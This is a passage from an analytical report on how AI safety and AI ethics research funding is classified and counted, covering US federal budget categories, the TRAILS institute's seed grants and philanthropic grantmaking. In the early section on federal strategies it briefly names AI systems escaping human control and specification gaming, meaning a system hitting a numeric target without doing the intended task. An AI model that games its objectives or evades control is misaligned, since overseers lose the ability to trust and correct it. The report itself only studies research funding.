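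The most extreme risks come under Strategy 4. The Executive Office names the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It also names specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the task its designers intended. An engineer who studies how an AI system might escape control would therefore fit under Strategy 4, while a political scientist who studies which institutions could prevent this would fit better under Strategy 3. Leaving all of Strategy 3 out of a count of safety funding would exclude the political scientist's project, even though both researchers are working on the same danger.

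Counting all of Strategy 3 would also be a mistake, because it includes research on using AI to improve healthcare or adapt to climate change, and on how AI will change education and work. Some of these projects may reduce harm from AI, but many would just use AI for a good purpose, as the water filters in the nanotechnology count used nanotechnology.

### A budget with no line for ethics or safety

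The government publishes a budget crosscut for AI research every year. It began with the budget request for fiscal 2020, after an executive order required agencies to account for AI research in a standard way. NITRD writes that this accounting "aligns AI R&D investments with the key strategies" of the 2019 plan. But the crosscut's tables divide the money only by agency and technical area, so readers can't see how much went to any strategy.

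The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) has the most detailed recent figures. The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, put the request for AI research at $3,316.1 million. Of this, $1,954.5 million was for "core" AI research and $1,361.6 million was for AI work within eleven other areas, such as robotics and data management. NIH had the largest share, at $1,117 million. NSF had $690.5 million and DARPA, the main military research agency, had $313.8 million.

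Two of the technical areas slightly resemble the missing columns. "Human interaction, communication and augmentation" includes research on the effects of computing on society, and has $180.8 million of AI research. But $118.2 million of that is NIH's, and NIH's plans for the area include digital prosthetics and implants. The cybersecurity and privacy area has $93.5 million of AI research, but the council gives work on attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals as an example of core AI.

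The council also explains any large change in an agency's budget, and these notes contain a few relevant amounts. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, requested $30 million more for computing facilities where teams could attack and defend AI systems to test them. Most compilers would count that as safety research. Other notes are harder to use because they combine safety with other work in a single amount. The Department of Homeland Security requested a $16 million increase for AI security, software assurance and data privacy. DARPA's core AI budget fell by $32.8 million, partly because it had finished two programmes, one on protecting AI from deceptive inputs and another on giving machines common sense, which is closer to capabilities research.

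These notes give changes in spending, so they can't be added up into a total. A single agency's budget doesn't work as a proxy either. NIST, which houses the US AI Safety Institute, requested $94.8 million for AI research, but its AI programmes also include brain-inspired computer hardware.

The $3.3 billion was the president's request, and Congress had approved about $3.0 billion for the previous year. NITRD describes the crosscut as covering "nondefense" investment, but about $676 million of the request, a fifth of the total, was for DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. The total is therefore not directly comparable with another country's civilian AI research budget.

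Any federal total for "AI safety" or "ELSI" is therefore an outsider's estimate. To make one, a researcher would have to identify the relevant programmes, find their awards, read the descriptions and decide how much of each award qualifies. NITRD's online repository of 140 programmes, which users can filter by strategy, partly helps with the first step. But it is a directory for researchers looking for funding, so the amounts would have to come from elsewhere.

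### What agencies listed under each strategy

In Appendix C of the budget supplement, the National Science and Technology Council matches programmes to strategies, with 24 entries under Strategy 3 and 17 under Strategy 4. Each entry has a short description and the name of the agency, but no dollar amount.

Many Strategy 3 entries are what a reader would expect. NIH was measuring public trust in AI tools that help doctors make decisions. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, was examining a risk assessment tool that New Jersey courts use when deciding whom to release before trial. NSF had one programme on the ethical consequences of new technologies and another on how software relates to its social and legal setting.

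Other entries are technical. The National Nuclear Security Administration was developing a mathematical foundation for verifying and validating AI methods, which closely matches the definition of Strategy 4. NIST was working on explainable AI and privacy-preserving machine learning. The patent office had three entries, including guidance on inventions made with AI, which is not safety research and may not be research.

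The US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up to develop ways to measure and test the safety of AI systems, is also under Strategy 3. In Appendix C it shares an entry with TRAILS, an institute that combines technical and social research on trust in AI. It also appears under Strategy 8, which covers partnerships with industry and universities, but not under Strategy 4, where the plan lists AI safety programmes.

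Many of the projects listed under Strategy 4 concern the military or transport. The Army was developing an "assurance and trust framework" for an autonomous Apache attack helicopter. The Air Force was testing how well its target recognition software performs in changing conditions. NASA was protecting aircraft systems from cyberattacks, including GPS spoofing, in which an attacker sends false satellite signals to mislead a navigation system. One listed DARPA programme, to let autonomous systems transfer what they have learned within a day, seems to be mainly about capabilities.

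Some entries fit the usual idea of AI safety. NIST was developing standards for managing the security of machine learning, and secure development practices for generative AI. But several of the most relevant NIST projects are listed under other strategies, as this selection shows.

| Programme | Agency | Strategy in Appendix C | Likely classification by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | NIST | 3 (implications) and 8 (partnerships) | Technical AI safety |
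| Mathematics for verifying AI methods | National Nuclear Security Administration | 3 (implications) | Technical AI safety |
| Guidance on AI-assisted inventions | Patent office | 3 (implications) | Patent policy |
| Assurance for an autonomous Apache | Army and a Defense Department testing office | 4 (safety) | Reliability of one weapon system |
| Protection against GPS spoofing | NASA | 4 (safety) | Aviation cybersecurity |
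| Guidelines for red-teaming generative AI | NIST | 5 (datasets and test environments) | Technical AI safety |
| Benchmarks for harmful AI capabilities | NIST | 6 (standards and benchmarks) | Technical AI safety |

The last column is a judgement, and some people would classify the Apache project differently. Making an autonomous helicopter reliable is a good example of AI safety under the Engineering Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, but it would probably not count under their Catastrophic Conception. Either way, someone who used Strategy 4 to measure safety research would include the helicopter and leave out the AI Safety Institute.

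### Why the lists can't be added up

Even if every entry had a dollar amount, adding up the lists would count some programmes more than once. TRAILS has two entries under Strategy 3 and a third under Strategy 8. An NSF programme on the responsible design of technology is listed under both Strategy 1, which covers basic research, and Strategy 3. A programme on sharing data without revealing private information is listed under Strategies 4 and 5, and again in a separate list for computer networks.

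Repeated entries don't all need the same correction. The data-sharing programme has an identical description each time, so a compiler could count it once and decide where it belongs. The Department of Transportation's Exploratory Advanced Research programme has three different descriptions. It covers safe and uncongested transport systems under Strategy 1, the privacy of people in experiments and bystanders in images under Strategy 3, and access to data for highway research under Strategy 5. Presumably only part of its budget goes to each purpose, so a compiler would need to divide it among them, but the appendix does not give the shares.

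The entries also contain mistakes. An Air Force project on positioning and navigation has the same description as the Army's Apache project, probably because somebody copied the wrong line. So even the number of entries is only a rough guide to the number of separate projects.

The appendix is meant to show Congress and other agencies which programmes support which priorities, and one programme can support several. The agencies also have different missions, so they may mean different things by a safe AI system. For the Army, it may be a helicopter that does what its commander expects, and for NASA, an aircraft.

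The appendix also doesn't establish that the US government regards ELSI research as safety research. The AI Safety Institute is probably listed under Strategy 3 because of how NIST grouped its work on trustworthy AI, and the listing doesn't make the institute's tests social research. The lists are useful for finding programmes, but whether a programme counts as safety depends on what its researchers do.

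### The Action Plan and the promised new research plan

The Trump administration rescinded the previous administration's main executive order on AI in January 2025. That order had led to some of the NIST work in Appendix C, including its red-teaming guidelines. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name doesn't affect whether CAISI's work is safety research, but a search of federal budgets for the word "safety" could now miss it.

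Technical safety research remained a federal priority, though officials described it in different terms. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls for breakthroughs in interpretability (how a model arrives at its outputs), control (keeping AI systems within the limits people set) and robustness (making them withstand attempts to fool them). The plan assigns DARPA to lead a programme on these problems with CAISI and NSF. The government's main argument is that the military can't safely use a model where lives are at stake if nobody can predict how it will behave.

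Interpretability is closely related to the explainability research that was part of Strategy 3 in 2023, so similar work has moved from a heading about ethics to a programme led by a defence agency. Anyone who tracked federal safety funding by official labels might see safety research rise and ELSI research fall, even if the same laboratories continued the same projects.

The Action Plan still includes social research. It calls for several agencies to study AI's effect on jobs and wages, and for a new workforce research hub at the Department of Labor. It also asks CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Although CAISI is a technical body, studying the political content of a model's answers looks more like research on AI's effects on society than like technical safety research.

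At the same time, the government's Action Plan tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, an important voluntary guide that covers AI's social risks for organisations that build or use AI. Appendix C lists NIST's work on the framework under Strategy 3. The instruction is a documented change to the content of federal ELSI work, but it does not show how much research funding changed.

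The Action Plan also promised a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, with interpretability, control and robustness as one priority and new ways of advancing AI's capabilities as another. The new plan had apparently not been published by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether ethics and safety will keep their separate headings.

The closest guide to current priorities is the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026). In it, officials write that artificial general intelligence could present "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". They also want to shape the governance of new technologies to help US competitiveness, which is a different aim from reducing harm. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, the strategy has twelve subfields of AI. These include interpretability and control,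 adversarial robustness, and privacy-preserving machine learning, but none is for ethics or social research. This omission is not surprising in a national security document, and the White House describes the subfields as illustrations of each area's scope.

The Next Web adds that the White House science office has not yet delivered the more detailed AI strategy that the August document promises. This strategy may or may not be the research plan promised in 2025.

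### NSF grants after January 2025

Researchers studying ethics and society faced a more direct threat from NSF. From April 2025 the agency cancelled more than 1,500 grants that it considered out of line with its new priorities. It named grants on diversity, equity and inclusion, and on misinformation.

Both subjects overlap with ELSI research on AI. A study of whether a hiring algorithm disadvantages women could fall under the first, and a study of how voters react to AI-generated videos could fall under the second. But many of the cancelled grants were for science education and had nothing to do with AI, so the total number of cancellations is a poor measure of how much AI-related ELSI research NSF ended. To measure that, someone would have to read the descriptions of the cancelled grants, as Maynard's group did for nanotechnology.

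Courts disagreed about whether agencies had to restore such grants. In June 2025, in *Thakur v. Trump*, a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate cancelled grants to University of California researchers. In August a federal judge in New York refused a similar request from 16 states, partly because claims for grant money probably belonged in a different court. Later that month the Supreme Court took much the same view of which court should hear claims over cancelled NIH grants.

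None of these cases was specifically about AI, but they matter for the count because two researchers with similar projects could have had different outcomes depending on where they worked. Anyone who counted each award at its original value would also include money that NSF never paid.

Separately, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the top White House science official expects overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. The $5 billion is for using AI in science, so funding for AI could grow while funding for other research shrinks. *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (Atlantic Council, 2026) adds that two White House documents from the same summer could change which scientists and projects receive funding.

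If NSF makes fewer grants for AI ethics in 2027, the reason could be the general decline, or the agency could be avoiding the subject. Comparing those grants with NSF's other awards in computing and social science would help show which explanation is right. A fall of 10% in all three groups would suggest a general cut, while a much larger fall in AI ethics alone would suggest that the agency had changed its priorities.

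## TRAILS: one $20 million institute under three counting rules

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) is a US research centre that studies what makes AI systems worth trusting and how people decide whether to trust them. NSF announced it on 4 May 2023 with a $20 million award, partly funded by NIST. The University of Maryland leads the institute, George Washington University (GW) co-leads it, and Morgan State University and Cornell University are partners.

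TRAILS is a bundled institute, and federal agencies listed it under implications and partnerships, not safety. It publishes short descriptions of the projects it funds with small grants, so outsiders can sort them one by one, as Maynard's group did with nanotechnology projects.

### Aims and lines of research

According to the award's public summary on *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a page in HigherGov's database of government awards, the institute aims to change how developers design AI systems so that communities can make informed choices about adopting them. It also aims to develop best practices for industry and government that encourage innovation while keeping people "safe, engaged, and informed".

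TRAILS divides its research into four parts, which it calls thrusts. The first is participatory design, in which people affected by an AI system help shape it. The second is technical work, in which computer scientists develop algorithms that are easier to understand and tools that make AI systems more robust.

The third thrust, led by the GW engineering professor David Broniatowski, is about how people make sense of AI. Researchers use psychological tests and experiments to find out whether an explanation of a system's output helps people understand it. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a GW professor of international affairs, leads the fourth thrust, on participatory governance. Its researchers compare how governments and companies oversee data and technology. Ethnographers, who study groups by observing them closely, also examine TRAILS itself to see how technical choices affect governance.

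Only the second thrust is clearly engineering, but NSF made the mixture a condition of funding. Its call for proposals, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), required applicants under the "Trustworthy AI" theme to combine the foundations of trust, the building of trustworthy systems, and ethical and societal considerations. It also warned that proposals without a clear plan for ambitious advances in basic AI research were unlikely to qualify. Neither a team of only lawyers and sociologists nor a team of engineers with no interest in ethics would have had much chance.

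NIST's interest is mainly in measurement. Its director at the time, Laurie Locascio, said that the ability to measure AI's trustworthiness and its effects on people was limited (NIST, 2023). According to George Washington University's *GW to Co-Lead New $20 million NSF Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2023), NIST staff were to work with TRAILS on benchmarks, test environments and certification methods. Most compilers would count much of that work as technical safety research, at least if the benchmarks measured reliability or safety.

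### What the award record shows

By September 2025, NSF had obligated, or legally committed, $17,190,049 of the $20 million, starting with an instalment of $2.25 million. The award runs until 31 May 2028, so a compiler working in late 2025 could have entered either $20 million or $17.2 million before deciding how to count ethics or governance work.

The record doesn't give the two agencies' shares. It lists $7,626,273 under a single NSF account, but this is probably an old running total rather than NSF's contribution, because the University of Maryland College of Information's project page, *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, gives the same figure as the amount awarded "to date".

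Other federal tables allow a rough estimate of the split between NIST and NSF. NITRD reports that NIST put $4.7 million into the NSF-led AI institutes in fiscal 2023 and $1.3 million in fiscal 2024, with nothing in the request for 2025. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) describes all 25 institutes and names NIST as a funder only for TRAILS. If all of NIST's money went to TRAILS, NIST provided about $6 million, or 30% of the award, and NSF provided the other $14 million or so. Any later payments by NIST would change the split.

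TRAILS has no public budget by thrust. Its seed grants are the best available evidence of how it divides its money between engineering and social research, although they make up only a small part of the award.

### Four rounds of seed grants

TRAILS has announced four rounds of seed grants, which are small awards that let researchers start a new collaboration and produce early results they can use to apply for larger grants elsewhere.

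| Round | Projects | Total | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 8 | just over $1.5 million | about $190,000 |
| September 2024 | 5 | $685,000 | $137,000 |
| July 2025 | 7 | just over $750,000 | about $107,000 |
| August 2026 | 5 | just over $515,000 | about $103,000 |

The total is about $3.45 million for 25 projects, or roughly 17% of the $20 million.

Some projects are plainly about preventing accidents. Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* describes a second-round project in which two computer scientists and engineers set out to make self-driving vehicles safer in varied traffic and around unpredictable drivers, using deep reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. A fourth-round project aims to help autonomous drones make safer predictions in cities. The researchers plan to reduce delays in the drone's decisions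 and test it in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles.

Another technical team is building an open-source framework for auditing language models, according to TRAILS (2025). The framework is meant to let people and organisations test a model for the properties that matter in their own setting, including in red-teaming exercises.

Several projects study trust. Two researchers at Maryland are analysing how people express confidence, uncertainty or concern about AI in written survey answers. They aim to develop a new way to measure public trust. In an earlier project, psychologists and engineers compared people's trust in health information from a chatbot and from a human, especially when the information is false.

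Two projects are about governance. In one, a team is using case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C., to examine how local officials apply broad AI principles in everyday practice. TRAILS expects the project to produce guidance for other cities and counties. In the other, the GW engineer Zoe Szajnfarber is studying how more mature fields control risk. She argues that AI governance usually focuses on the model or the data, while those fields assign different risks to different people and organisations.

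Education also gets a substantial share. One team is asking young people, parents and teachers what AI literacy means to them. Another is developing a four-course certificate in responsible AI for public health workers. A third adapted AI tools for improving teaching so they would work for music, art and physical education.

The music and art project led to further grants, including $4.5 million from the Gates and Walton foundations to improve AI tools for teaching mathematics. That is a success for a seed grant, but it would be a mistake to count the $4.5 million as safety funding just because the seed money came from a trustworthy AI institute.

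TRAILS also makes smaller awards outside these rounds. In March 2026 it announced 11 grants of up to $25,000 each for community projects, according to GW Engineering's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026). The grants add at most $275,000, mainly for education and public engagement.

### Sorting the projects

The table below sorts the 17 projects from the second, third and fourth rounds, which together received about $1.95 million. It excludes the eight first-round projects. The sorting is a judgement based on short public summaries, not a classification by TRAILS or its funders.

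Each project is in the group that matches the main thing its researchers planned to produce:

- **Technical safety:** a method or test for making AI systems more reliable or finding their faults
- **Governance:** knowledge about rules, institutions or procedures for controlling AI
- **Ethics and social research:** knowledge about how people understand AI, respond to it or are affected by it
- **Other:** teaching materials, or help with using AI for some other purpose

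TRAILS has published the total and the range of grant sizes for each of these rounds, but not the amount each project received. The dollar figures are therefore estimates based on the assumption that every project in a round received the same amount.

| Group | Projects | Estimated amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Self-driving vehicles; drones; auditing framework; tests of question-answering models; language models in disasters | $561,000 | 29% |
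| Governance | Local governments; lessons from mature fields | $210,000 | 11% |
| Ethics and social research | False health advice; social media in crises; young people and families; public red-teaming; copyright and jurors; rebuilding trust; trust in everyday language | $801,000 | 41% |
| Other | AI tools for music, art and physical education; toolkit for university chatbots; public health certificate | $377,000 | 19% |

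Five of the projects could reasonably go in a different category. The public red-teaming project is the hardest to place. Its participants compete to find faults in AI models, which is technical safety work, but the researchers mainly want data on how social factors and participation affect people's trust. The social media team is building a simulation of how platforms spread vital information and harmful content in an emergency, and this could also count as a safety test of the platforms' algorithms.

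The toolkit for university chatbots is under "other" because it is mainly a planning guide for staff and students who want to build them. But it draws on NIST's work on trustworthy AI and is supposed to make the chatbots more secure, so some compilers would call it technical safety.

Two of the technical projects might not belong in their group. One team is collecting difficult questions about images to compare AI models with skilled people. Finding a model's weaknesses is useful for safety, but developers can use the same questions to make the model more capable. The other team is using data from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires to study language models as a source of information during disasters. It wants to measure how trustworthy the models are and improve them, but much of the work is about how people decided to evacuate.

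Counting the three doubtful projects outside the technical group as technical safety would raise that group's total to about $943,000, or 48% of the money. Excluding the two doubtful projects already in the group would instead lower it to about $347,000, or 18%.

The unknown grant sizes matter almost as much. In July 2025, for example, grants ranged from $50,000 to $150,000, so the three technical projects in that round could have received between $150,000 and $450,000 in total. Based on the published ranges, technical projects across all three rounds could have received between about $305,000 and $760,000, even if every project stays in its group.

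### Applying the rules to the seed money

Whole-award counting includes all $1.95 million if safety is one of TRAILS's main aims. The art and music project counts along with the drones because the rule applies to the institute's award, not to its individual grants. A compiler who treated each seed grant as a separate award would leave out the art and music project.

Exclusion leaves only the $561,000 for technical safety. Apportionment raises this to about $772,000 if governance qualifies.

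Apportionment can also include social research that aims to reduce harm, in line with the Safety Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour. The projects on false health advice, social media in crises and public red-teaming would probably qualify, which raises the total to about $1.15 million. The copyright project, which tests how potential jurors judge whether two works are substantially similar, would not qualify. It may help courts decide cases fairly, but it has little to do with making AI less harmful.

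A compiler who counts only work on catastrophic risk would get a figure close to zero. None of the 17 summaries mentions such a risk, although someone could use the auditing framework to test for dangerous abilities.

### Applying the rules to the $20 million

The seed grants are only part of the award, so counting all of it requires an assumption about how TRAILS spends the rest. We could assume that TRAILS spends the full $20 million in the same proportions as the 17 seed grants, or that each of the four thrusts receives $5 million, with education and administration divided equally among them. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, but their results differ enough to be useful.

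| Rule | 17 seed grants | $20 million, in seed-grant proportions | $20 million, equal thrusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-award counting | $1.95 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Exclusion | $0.56 million | $5.8 million | $5 million |
| Apportionment, governance qualifies | $0.77 million | $7.9 million | $10 million |
| Apportionment, governance and harm-reducing social research qualify | $1.15 million | $11.8 million | $10 million to $20 million |

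The last cell is a range because it depends on how much of the work on participation and sense-making aims to reduce harm.

Exclusion gives nearly the same estimate under both assumptions, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The first estimate could range from $3.6 million to $9.7 million depending on how the five doubtful seed projects are classified. It also depends on the first round, whose $1.5 million is almost as much as the other three rounds combined. The estimate would be about $3.3 million if none of that money went to technical safety and about $12 million if all of it did, though both extremes are unlikely.

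Seed grants may also understate the technical share. They fund new collaborations between disciplines, so they may attract more social research than the institute's core programme does. NSF also insisted on basic AI research. If half the award paid for technical safety, the total under exclusion would be $10 million.

The total depends most on whether safety is assumed to be one of the institute's main aims. Under whole-award counting, that assumption determines whether all $20 million counts or none does. Counting governance as safety adds between $2.1 million and $5 million, and doubling the technical thrust's share from a quarter to a half adds $5 million.

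The official descriptions leave open whether TRAILS counts as AI safety funding. Ventsias (2023) writes in *UMD to Lead New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* that TRAILS will develop technologies "designed to promote trust and mitigate risks". Mitigating risks is a safety aim under a broad definition, but promoting trust may not be.

### Is increasing trust the same as reducing danger?

The institute's case for combining engineering with participation and governance starts with how AI systems go wrong. Broniatowski points out that training data can reflect the values and biases of the people who designed the system or labelled the data. Users may not notice this and may treat the output as objective. Developers can easily miss the resulting harms, because many of them fall on groups whose concerns had no influence on the design.

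If this is right, including those groups in the design process is a way to find faults. For example, a speech recognition team whose members all have similar accents might not discover that its emergency-call software misunderstands other callers until some of those callers test it. Governance then gives someone the power to insist on a repair. Aaronson puts the argument more strongly: "There is no trust without participation and no accountability without participation".

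That seems too strong, since most people trust lifts without having helped to design or regulate them. NSF itself says people trust technologies such as cars and electric lighting because they are reliable, predictable and subject to rigorous standards. Participation is most useful for finding harms that affected people can recognise. It is less likely to reveal that a drone's vision fails in certain light, which engineers can discover in a simulation.

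The main objection to counting TRAILS as safety funding is that people can trust a system more without it becoming any less dangerous. The institute's funders and leaders often connect trust with use. NSF's call describes trustworthiness as "key to accelerating its acceptance and adoption". Hal Daumé III, the computer scientist who directs TRAILS, says of people who don't see what they care about reflected in AI that "if they don't trust it, they won't want to use it".

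Wider use can increase total harm even when each use becomes safer. Suppose a medical chatbot has a million conversations a year and gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 10,000, or 1,000 in total. Engineers then reduce the rate to 8 in 10,000, but a campaign to build trust raises the number of conversations to 1.5 million, so the total rises to 1,200. The extra users may still be better off if they would otherwise have found worse advice or none, but the campaign did not make the chatbot safer.

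TRAILS can fairly reply that its stated aim is for people's trust to match how trustworthy a system is, which sometimes means persuading people to trust AI less. Research on false health advice could do that, and a person who stops relying on a chatbot's wrong answer about medicines is safer even if the chatbot stays the same. In its call, NSF also treats "trustworthy" and "trusted" as separate goals and asks for both.

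The reply works better for some projects than for others. In the fourth round, Broniatowski and the Cornell psychologist Valerie Reyna are using reports of AI failures to study why people react differently to the same event. They will test whether explanations that fit a person's values rebuild trust better than detailed technical information. Such an explanation could correct an exaggerated fear if the developer has fixed the fault, but it could encourage people to go back to a dangerous system if the developer hasn't. The drone project is also meant to earn users' trust, but by making the drones safer.

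The objection therefore removes very different amounts under different counting rules. A compiler who uses whole-award counting and decides that trust, not safety, is the main aim of TRAILS would remove all $20 million, including the work on drones and self-driving vehicles. Under the broadest version of apportionment, the total already excludes the projects on rebuilding trust and on trust in everyday language, so the objection would remove at most the public red-teaming project. That project is worth about $107,000, or $1.1 million if the whole award follows the same proportions.

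## Philanthropy: safety funders and other foundations pay for similar work under different names

Private donors also pay for research on the law, ethics and social effects of AI, but only some of them call it safety. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks usually treat governance research as part of AI safety and pay for it from the same fund as technical work. The Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and others pay for some very similar research without calling it safety. People who compile safety totals mostly start from the safety donors' grant lists, so they tend to count all of those donors' governance grants and none of the similar grants from other foundations.

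### How Coefficient Giving files its grants

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, Navigating Transformative AI, had made more than 480 grants by March 2026. According to a copy of the fund's page on Longterm Wiki, separate leads handle technical safety, governance and policy, and capacity building (training people and supporting organisations that work on catastrophic risks). A fourth lead runs projects for the possibility that very powerful AI arrives soon.

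On its page, the fund justifies all this work with one list of dangers: misuse, accidents, loss of control and drastic social change. Better engineering could reduce some of these dangers, but reducing others also depends on laws and institutions. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists governance with alignment and control as part of the field of AI safety and security that the funder helped to start. A smaller funder also groups governance with technical safety. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, these will be the new fund's main areas of support.

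Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from around the end of 2020, defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect the social outcomes of AI. Most ELSI research would fit that definition, but the funder concentrates on work that could improve the outcome of "transformative AI", especially work that could prevent a catastrophe. The term means software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The researchers don't need to share the funder's aim, and much of the work is about more immediate problems.

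Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered six subjects, including law, but excluded work without likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks. Liability and antitrust were among the legal topics. A study of how strict liability affects developers of powerful models could have qualified, but a study of compensation for patients after a faulty AI diagnosis probably could not.

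Another of the six subjects was "technical AI governance", which includes testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Much of this work is engineering, so excluding everything that Coefficient Giving calls governance would also exclude some work that most people would call technical safety.

### Why a safety funder pays for policy research

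To explain its interest in governance, Open Philanthropy starts with an example from 1991. As the Soviet Union broke up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would reach terrorists or hostile states. Its report impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a programme that had helped to eliminate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy uses the example to argue that policy research can reduce a catastrophic risk, not that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. MacArthur now belongs to a coalition that funds work on AI and society under names other than AI safety.

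Open Philanthropy also cautions that it is often hard to know whether a policy would help or do harm. For example, tighter rules in the US and Europe might make AI safer, or they might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

The funder illustrates the effect of this uncertainty with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.

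Open Philanthropy had run into this problem more often in governance than in technical research. A total of safety funding can't show this, because it measures only spending. A policy grant that made a catastrophe more likely would add as much to the total as an equally large grant that made one less likely.

### Governance grants and mixed grants

The best-known governance grant is the $55 million over five years that Open Philanthropy committed in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET advises governments on subjects such as great-power competition over technology. More recent grants are smaller. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* records $2,995,207 for GovAI, which researches AI governance and trains people for the field. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records $1,167,513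 for another group's work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy filed both of these grants under potential risks from advanced AI.

Some grants, like the TRAILS award, mix technical and governance work. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, the grant was for a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs. The grant description gives only the total amount.

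Open Philanthropy once listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and guessed what share of each had supported that work. It put 22 grants above 90%, four between 35% and 90%, and 11 below 35%. CSET was in the top group, so at least $49.5 million of its $55 million would count as governance.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was in the middle group, so by this guess between $10.5 million and $27 million of it supported governance. That range is wide enough to change any estimate of the funder's early governance spending. Open Philanthropy said the figures were "just guesses" and had no official role in its budgeting.

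### The governance share of recent giving

Coefficient Giving publishes a total for its AI safety work and a figure for technical safety, but no figure for governance. The chief executive's letter, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), describes the technical, governance and capacity-building teams separately but gives an annual amount only for technical research. The best available estimate for governance is the total minus the technical figure. The totals in the table are from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the technical figures are from Berger's letter.

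| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety total | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |
| Technical safety | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Everything else | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6 times |

Work outside technical safety made up 73% of the total in 2024 and 55% in 2025. Governance accounted for less than that, because these shares also include training and security work. The totals may even leave out part of the governance budget, since Coefficient Giving describes them as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding".

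At least some governance work is probably included. In the same update, Coefficient Giving cites a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI as an example of its own growth. Epoch collects data on AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI. Berger discusses the renewal under the governance team's work, and that team's head was one of the two people who recommended it.

The choice of rule also affects how fast the field seems to be growing. Counting only technical research gives a much smaller total for 2025, but one that more than tripled in a year, while the total for everything roughly doubled. The split between technical and other work may change again in 2026, when Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for technical alignment research.

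### An overview that leaves out ethics but keeps governance

The overview that collected the early estimates for 2017 to 2020 also includes its own count, with data up to 2024. This count covers work on reducing risks from advanced AI and leaves out fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and effects on the labour market, on the grounds that research on advanced AI is more neglected and matters more in the long term.

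Governance research still counts as AI safety funding, despite the exclusion rule. The source lists GovAI, CSET and Epoch as organisations that work on non-technical areas of AI safety, and its data include grants for such work. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $6.9 million in 2023. Without that grant, the funder's total for the year would fall by 15%, from $46 million to $39.1 million.

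Counting CSET could make a bigger difference to the total. Open Philanthropy has given about $336 million to AI safety, according to the overview. If that includes the $55 million for CSET, a single governance grant accounts for 16% of it.

Government awards that mix the two kinds of work are less likely to be counted than mixed grants from safety donors, which would normally be counted in full. The author estimates that academic research contributed $11 million in 2023, including $10 million from an NSF programme on safe machine learning. That leaves $1 million for all other academic work, so the estimate can't include TRAILS, whose first instalment alone was $2.25 million.

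### A dataset with governance as a separate category

A dataset from July 2026 lists 79 grants worth $763.6 million and sorts most of them by subject. Each grant has a specific amount, recipient and year, and comes from a donor, government or company that the compiler considers part of the safety field. Governance is one of the subjects, so readers can exclude the grants listed under it.

By this count, governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so removing governance would lower the combined figure of $43 million by 43%. The effect on the whole field is much smaller, because governance received $28.7 million in 2022 and 2023 together, about 12% of the roughly $242 million in grants that the dataset lists for those years. Field-building is the largest subject overall, at $326.1 million, and includes training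 for people who go on to work in governance or technical safety.

The compiler says governance funding rose 46-fold over five years. But the published series omits 2019, the year of the CSET grant. That grant is three times the 2023 figure, so governance funding probably peaked in 2019 if each grant counts in the year the funder announced it.

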